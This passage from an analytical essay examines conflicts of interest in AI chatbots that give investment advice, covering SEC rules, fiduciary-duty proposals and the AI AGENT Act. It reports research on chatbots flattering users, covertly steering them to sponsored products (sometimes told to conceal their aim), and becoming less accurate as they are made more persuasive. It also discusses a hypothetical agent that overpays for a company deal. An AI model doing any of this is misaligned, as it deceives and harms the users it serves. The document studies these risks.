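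The SEC gave two reasons for its proposal that apply well to a superhuman adviser. Software can quickly spread a conflict of interest to a huge number of investors, and a firm may build one in unintentionally. Besides recommendations, the proposal covered features that encourage people to trade, which Regulation Best Interest may miss.

Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, objected that the SEC had lost faith in disclosure and in the belief that "informed investors are able to think for themselves". The coin-jar and house-price experiments make that belief hard to defend as a general rule. Peirce (2023) had a stronger argument when she doubted that firms could carry out the rules. The SEC cited research suggesting that most AI models' inferences are difficult or impossible to explain, yet it expected firms to understand their technology well enough to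 find the conflicts in it.

The breadth of the proposed rules made this worse. The SEC's description of technologies similar to predictive analytics included lookup tables, and a broker might have had to document a conflict review for an ordinary retirement calculator. *SEC's New Rules on Use of Data Analytics*, a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argued that the proposal covered much more than most people would call predictive analytics. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

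In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It does not intend to issue a final version, and would have to issue a new proposal if it changed its mind.

A narrower rule, limited to software that recommends or ranks investments, would have met much of the objection about breadth. But even the SEC's original version would not have covered most chatbots, because it applied only to brokers and investment advisers. Mills was concerned with companies that fall outside British financial regulation. Protecting the retiree from a conflicted chatbot would take both a duty as strong as the SEC's and regulation that covers the company providing the chatbot.

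### How a chatbot acquires a conflict

A chatbot has no savings or career, but the companies behind it have reasons to prefer some answers to others. Those reasons can affect its advice in at least four ways:

| Source of the conflict | How it could affect the retiree | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Fund B's manager pays to appear in or beside the answer. | The advertising contract |
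| Referral fees | The developer earns money if the retiree buys Fund B through a link. | Payment records |
| Operator instructions | A bank builds its assistant on another company's model and tells it to mention the bank's own fund first. | The hidden instructions the bank wrote |
| Training for engagement | Users return more often to a chatbot that praises their plans, so it learns to approve of Fund B. | Tests of the model's behaviour |

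Of the four, only training may leave no written record. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withdrew an update that had made the chatbot excessively flattering, though nobody had paid for flattery and OpenAI had not wanted it. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributed the flattery to several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

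Developers have taken different positions on payments. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay it a fee for each sale but product results would be unsponsored. It also said that when several merchants sold the same item, it could rank them partly by whether they offered its checkout service. This gives merchants who pay OpenAI a small advantage, which OpenAI justified as a convenience for the buyer.

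In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what the chatbot recommends. It also promised not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it. The following month Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising. It argued in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) that even separate advertisements would give a developer a reason to maximise engagement.

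Both companies have a commercial interest in these arguments, since OpenAI has a very large number of non-paying users and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. An outsider can easily see whether a chatbot shows advertisements, but checking that advertisers don't influence its answers takes much more work.

### Whether users notice sponsored advice

Experiments suggest that users can't do that checking themselves. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies. The participants had trouble detecting the advertisements and preferred replies in which the advertisements were hidden.

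In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how persuasion by a chatbot affects people's choices. In two experiments, 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With sponsored placement in the search engine, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, barely above the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% chose one.

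Most participants did not notice the steering, and fewer than one in ten detected it when the researchers told the model to conceal its aim. Labelling books as "Sponsored", which is almost exactly what advertising rules usually require, did not significantly reduce the effect.

Choosing a book is low-stakes, and a sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other. But Greubel and colleagues' chatbot steered people to a plainly worse fund, so the danger extends beyond options that are about equally good.

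Current safeguards do not reliably stop models from favouring the company over the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's, and most models favoured the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The rates differed a good deal between models, so developers evidently have some control over this behaviour.

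An examiner can repeat the same conversation a thousand times, and so could detect steering too slight for users like the retiree to notice in a single conversation. Suppose a chatbot recommends Fund B in 10% of 1,000 test conversations when nobody is paying for the recommendation, and in 15% of another 1,000 when somebody is. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points is strong evidence that payment affects the recommendation. The examiner does not have to decide which fund is better to show this.

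The test requires the developer to provide the same model and instructions that its customers get. It also requires a comparison version without the payment, which is easy to produce when the conflict comes from a line in the instructions and much harder when it comes from training.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it.

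The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and whether it knew anything about the participant:

- Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%.
- Instructions on how to persuade raised it by as much as 27%. The most effective told the model to concentrate on giving facts and evidence.
- Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average.
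- Larger models were more persuasive, but the differences in training mattered more.

The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. A conversation was considerably more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and they became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that about 30% of those from the most persuasive combination were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Apparently, a model made to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

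Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. Models were much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts.

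The small effect of personalisation is mildly reassuring for people who worry about chatbots exploiting what they know about each user. The finding about training is more worrying, because a developer can change a model's training for all its users at once. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so a company would not need a frontier model to build a very effective sales chatbot.

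### From political opinions to purchases

People may be more careful when spending their own savings than when changing a political opinion on a questionnaire, which puts none of their money at risk. A client can also take time to decide, ask a relative or look up a fund's fee. Participants in these studies were paid to stay in the conversation, while a customer who feels pressured can leave. So a 16-point change in a political rating can't be converted into a percentage of people who would buy Fund B.

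Other differences make buyers easier to influence than voters. Voters usually have loyalties and have heard the opposing arguments, whereas the retiree may never have heard of either fund. A voter arguing with a political chatbot also knows that it favors one side, while the retiree has asked for help and has no reason to expect the chatbot to work against their interests.

How the models persuaded people therefore matters more here than the sizes of the political effects. The models gave detailed reasons, figures and prompt answers to objections, which people generally take as signs of a competent adviser. A retiree who asks a chatbot to justify Fund B might get 20 relevant facts about its managers, past returns and holdings, most of them true. The retiree could spend an afternoon checking them all and still not notice that the chatbot never mentioned Fund A.

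## Proposals to make AI developers fiduciaries

The retiree is unlikely to notice that a chatbot has left out Fund A, so several scholars want to make the developer responsible instead. As a fiduciary, the developer would have to serve the retiree's interests whether or not the retiree spotted a problem. The idea began as a privacy proposal.

### From personal data to advice

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2016) argued that online companies should owe their users duties similar to a doctor's duty not to sell a patient's secrets. He called such companies information fiduciaries, because their relationship with users gives them special duties over what they learn. He wanted to protect privacy in a way that would survive the American constitution's guarantee of free speech. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he based the case on users' dependence on companies,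 which use people's data to predict and control what they do and sell other companies access to them.

Confidentiality alone would not help the retiree much, because a developer could guard the retiree's pension statement perfectly and still recommend Fund B. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to what an assistant does for its user. They pointed out that assistants such as Alexa and Siri can appear to serve users while having built-in conflicts of interest. At a minimum, they wanted developers to show users those conflicts clearly.

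### Filling the gaps in consent

No contract or instruction covers everything a complex system might do, so gaps would remain even if people read the terms they accept online, which most never do. A retiree who tells an assistant to "invest cautiously" has not said how much a low fee matters, or whether to keep some cash for emergencies.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, treat fiduciary duty as a remedy for such gaps. In the economic theory they describe, loyalty and care are the terms both sides would have agreed to if they could have negotiated every detail. They add that software can learn to exploit consent. A system trained to maximise ad clicks may find screen layouts that get people to agree to things they don't understand, even if no designer intended it. They therefore argue that consent does not discharge the duty, and that the developer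 must also design the system so that when users consent, doing so is in their interests.

They offer a six-step procedure for designing or auditing such a system. For the retiree's assistant, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Context.** The assistant advises on retirement savings, so the norms of investment advice apply.
2. **Identification.** The retiree is the person it must serve. The manager of Fund B is not.
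3. **Assessment.** The developer works out what is in the retiree's interests.
4. **Aggregation.** If clients' interests conflict, the developer balances them without favouritism or self-interest.
5. **Loyalty.** The developer aligns the system with those interests and follows any specific rules, such as a ban on manipulative design.
6. **Care.** The developer meets the standard of prudence for that kind of advice.

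The third step is the hardest. An assistant could learn the retiree's interests from past behaviour, but if the retiree once sold everything in a panic, it might mistake that for a preference. Benthall and Shekman observe that people may want a fiduciary because they cannot act in their own best interest. Asking people directly is also unreliable, since their answers change with the wording. Benthall and Shekman also advise against letting the system keep learning its goals from users as it operates, because it could then influence the evidence of what users want.

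The law sometimes makes a client's interests easier to identify. American trustees follow the prudent investor rule, which defines a beneficiary's interests largely by modern portfolio theory, so a trustee can concentrate on risk-adjusted returns. This makes the duty easier to check, but it ignores unusual wishes, such as a beneficiary's political objection to owning oil companies. Benthall and Shekman do not claim that following their steps would guarantee compliance with the law.

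### An undertaking made by design

Benthall and Shekman leave open which companies should owe the duty. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants people use over long periods already meet the conditions for it:

1. Developers have continuing discretion over matters central to users' welfare. They choose an assistant's training, personality and memory, and can change them at any time.
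2. Users cannot protect themselves. They can adjust settings or leave, but they cannot inspect the training or verify that the assistant is serving them.
3. Users come to rely on the developer's judgement as they share more about themselves and adapt the assistant to their needs.
4. Discretion over someone's welfare is not enough, since employers have it over their employees without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that.
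5. Developers give this undertaking through design. They build assistants that express attentiveness, constancy and concern, which invites users to rely on them.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. Lange believes that such an undertaking can bind a developer even if its terms of service disclaim it. English judges, who also look for an undertaking, might be harder to persuade after the car loan cases. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that American common law would impose the duty. Agency law requires the client to control the agent's actions directly, and it treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. They conclude that legislators would have to create the duty.

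Lange's test also may not cover one-off advice. The undertaking is stronger when developers build an assistant for sensitive advice, when the assistant invites users to disclose a lot, and when users rely on it for a long time. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months would qualify, but a tool used for a single session might not. A retiree could lose $89,000 by acting on one answer from such a tool. Regulation Best Interest would protect the same retiree even if a broker made only one recommendation.

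Once a developer has given the undertaking, Lange derives four duties from it:

| Duty | What the developer owes users | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its commercial interests ahead of theirs | Separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design and train the assistant. Have outsiders review the training, and record the reasons for decisions. |
| Care | To discover harms that users cannot see for themselves | Monitor conversations across many users for gradual harm. Write down how staff should respond, and let independent reviewers examine the monitoring. |
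| Candour | To disclose important facts at the start and whenever they change | Promise only what the company can sustain. Announce major changes in advance, with reasons, and give users time to leave with their history. |
| Good faith | To revise the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship | Review major changes against what users signed up for. Record the grounds, and offer settings that leave the choice to users where possible. |

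A developer that could detect a harmful pattern but doesn't look for it has already breached the duty of care, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange anticipates that a company might design its systems so that it can't detect such patterns, then cite privacy as the reason. He would accept that design if privacy were the real reason, but not if the company wanted to avoid knowing about the harm. He also concedes that monitoring gives the developer more power over users, which adds to the imbalance that justified the duty.

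### Instructions the user cannot see

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, offers a more concrete test of loyalty. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user is satisfied and doesn't know that the item was available for $25 less. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

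Companies can produce this result through the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives along with the user's request. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai would add loyalty, arguing that these three aims are not enough because the agent bought the right item within the budget and caused no obvious harm.

Riedl and Desai criticise the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranked instructions from the company and from businesses using its models above those from users. It gave, as an example of acceptable behaviour, an assistant declining to discuss a competitor's product. Riedl and Desai accept that this may be fine when the assistant plainly works for the seller, but not when it is a shopping agent that supposedly works for the buyer. By the same reasoning, a bank's chatbot could promote the bank's fund if everyone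 understood that its job was to sell, but not if the bank offered it to the retiree as an adviser.

Loyalty to the user can also conflict with a developer's good intentions. In a variation on the example, the agent chooses the more expensive seller because that seller opposes cruelty to animals, a value the agent acquired in training. Nobody receives a commission, but the user pays more because of someone else's values. Riedl and Desai think this would also breach a human agent's duty.

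Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that developers who make a chatbot behave like a trusted adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. If payday lenders had funded the developer, for example, the chatbot would have to disclose this when asked about small-business loans, and if a conflict were serious enough, it might have to refuse to answer. Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe loyalty by placing the duty on the companies behind the chatbot. Genasci Smith and colleagues agree that companies should owe the duty, because software has no money to compensate anyone.

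### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The best-known critique of Balkin's idea is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019). Companies already owe fiduciary duties to their shareholders, and many technology companies operate under Delaware law, which makes those duties the directors' main concern. If Fund B's manager offers the developer a commission, accepting it would benefit the shareholders and harm the retiree, so the directors cannot be wholly loyal to both.

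Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* defends the proposal. Benthall and Shekman explain the answer to the objection that a duty to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Directors may pursue profits only within the law, and this duty would be one more legal limit. Breaking it would also expose shareholders to fines and a damaged reputation. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that healthcare and financial firms already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

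This answers the legal puzzle better than the practical one. Suppose a developer earns $2,000 a year by steering the retiree's $200,000 into Fund B, and has a one in fifty chance of getting caught. The penalty for steering that client would have to exceed $100,000 to make it unprofitable on average. Directors who care only about shareholders would obey the duty if it were well enforced, but might ignore it otherwise.

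Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would make legislators complacent. A company could call itself loyal while keeping a business model built on surveillance, and governments might give up on stronger measures against its market power. Lange replies by limiting the proposal to long-term use of AI assistants and treating it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. But he warns that developers might adopt a few of his measures, claim to be compliant, and leave the conflict of interest intact. Khan and Pozen's worry is most convincing when a company depends on advertising, because the conflict is then a large part of its business. A developer funded by subscriptions would lose less by removing the conflict.

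### What is best for the user

A financial adviser's client wants help with money, but a general-purpose assistant may discuss a pension, a marriage and back pain with the same person. "Best interest" has no single meaning across all three, and Erickson acknowledges that its meaning may also differ between cultures.

Benthall and Shekman answer that nobody is a fiduciary for every purpose. A lawyer has a duty to serve a client's legal interests but no duty to improve the client's diet, and an assistant's duty could likewise depend on the task. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty only when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only within the task the user assigned. They would start with sectors such as health and finance, where professional standards already exist.

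That works for instructions such as "move my pension", but less well for a conversation that changes subject. If the retiree mentions a divorce while discussing investments, good financial advice may depend on the marriage, and the assistant has to decide how much to discuss it. Legislators could still write some rules without defining the user's interests, such as a ban on payments from fund managers, which would apply in every context.

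The opposite problem arises when a developer is confident that it knows users' interests. Lawyers disagree about whether loyalty means following a client's directions or using judgement to serve the client's best interests. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests view because users can't give complete instructions to a system they don't understand. They suggest that a financial assistant might learn what a client values and then recommend what a more patient person with the same values would choose. But a retiree who wants to travel now, while still healthy, may reasonably object to an assistant that keeps recommending saving.

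Erickson answers that a fiduciary should advise without acting as a moral authority. A chatbot could answer a question about vaping and explain the risks, but refuse requests that are illegal or highly unethical. Erickson offers no exact rule for cases in between, but would consider how severe and likely a harm is and whether it affects other people.

Lange uses the duty of good faith to limit paternalism. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it thinks this is good for them. The developer announces and explains the change, and expects to lose business. It has been loyal and candid, but Lange still finds a breach, because users did not authorise the developer to reshape the assistant around its own idea of their good. It would be a breach even if the change did benefit users, much as a patient may refuse a treatment that would work.

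A developer acting in good faith may still make changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse, provided those are its real reasons. The protection also applies only after people have started using an assistant, so on Lange's account a developer that builds an overbearing assistant from the beginning commits no breach, and users who dislike it have to find another.

### Proving disloyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the duty. A user who never learns about the cheaper hotel or fund has no reason to sue, and the loss is often too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The researchers want Congress to require developers to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. Reporting would help with visible failures, such as an agent that deletes a user's emails, but a developer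 that profits from quietly steering users has less reason to look for that steering.

Lange would make disloyalty easier to prove by not requiring evidence of harm. A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because she had a conflict of interest. Investigators could therefore examine how a developer made its decisions and would not need experts to show that its advice was bad. For example, a memo may be enough if it shows that managers rejected a more honest version of the assistant because users spent less time with it.

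A conflict of interest is harder to address when it lies in an AI assistant's training. Under fiduciary principles, a developer must eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither. An inspector can separate a human adviser's commission from the advice, but Lange thinks engagement is hard to separate with current methods from what an assistant learns, because the developer may be training it partly to increase engagement.

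He distinguishes three kinds of training signal. Feedback that tracks real benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings measure benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows about a flaw and leaves it uncorrected to protect engagement. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict from the start. A regulator would still have to decide which kind of signal a developer was using, and the developer could describe almost any popular feature as beneficial.

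### The AI AGENT Act

A bill before the US Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, would impose some of these duties. Senator Mark Warner released a draft in June 2026, and the bill was introduced on 21 July (U.S. Congress, 2026). It is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

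The bill would let people appoint AI agents to act for them on large online platforms. In return, companies offering the agents would have to register with the FTC. Under the June draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), an agent may not:

- benefit itself to the user's detriment
- cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm
- act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
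- use personal data for advertising or profiling

It must also act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person" and keep records of its actions, which users can request. Nobody could waive these duties by contract or "by any form of user consent". The draft is therefore stricter than the fiduciary duty of American investment advisers, whose clients can consent to many conflicts of interest. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so steering a million retirees would be very expensive if discovered.

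The draft's wording leaves several problems for the retiree. It covers agents that act on platforms with more than 50 million American customers, so it apparently wouldn't cover an agent that traded only through Robinhood, which has roughly 29 million. It also wouldn't cover a chatbot that recommended Fund B but left the retiree to buy it. The required records would show that an agent bought Fund B, but not necessarily that it considered Fund A. Finally, the draft forbids actions that benefit the agent, but it defines the agent as software, and any commission would go to the company. A court could probably address this last problem under the other duties.

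The standard of care is also low for a superhuman adviser, which could easily outperform an ordinarily prudent person and still do much worse than it could. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by misreading a request to "book a good hotel in New York".

European law already contains a narrower duty of this kind. Benthall and Shekman note that the Data Governance Act of 2022 requires companies that manage people's data-sharing choices to act as fiduciaries for those people. The duty covers data handling, so it would not require a chatbot's developer to be loyal to users when the chatbot recommends a fund.

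### OpenAI's commitment to human intent

Companies can also make promises without waiting for legislation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, and never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

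These promises come close to a duty of loyalty and address the hidden instructions that worried Riedl and Desai. But the second promise covers only OpenAI's own products, and many people use its models through other companies' services.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI called faithfulness "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries for its models, businesses that build on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits set by both.

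Faithfulness in this sense differs from fiduciary loyalty because several people's intentions count, and the user's do not come first. If a bank tells its assistant to mention Fund B before other funds, the bank's intention conflicts with the retiree's. An honest assistant would not lie about the fee, and respect for human agency should favour telling the retiree about alternatives. But an assistant can be truthful about Fund B and faithful to the bank while giving the retiree worse advice than a fiduciary would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so Riedl and Desai's objection to the order of command probably still applies.

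OpenAI's approach does have an advantage over a broad best-interest duty, because an assistant that starts from people's goals is less likely to override the retiree who would rather travel than save. As part of the value of care, the assistant is also meant to consider people's circumstances and follow relevant professional norms, so it might ask about the retiree's other savings before recommending anything.

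The greater difference is in who can enforce the promise. A fiduciary cannot rewrite its duties when they become inconvenient, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec, trains its models to follow it and can revise it. The FTC has pursued other AI companies for deceptive claims, so it might be able to act if OpenAI broke a public commitment. It would first have to discover that the model's behaviour, or the purpose of its training, differed from what OpenAI had promised.
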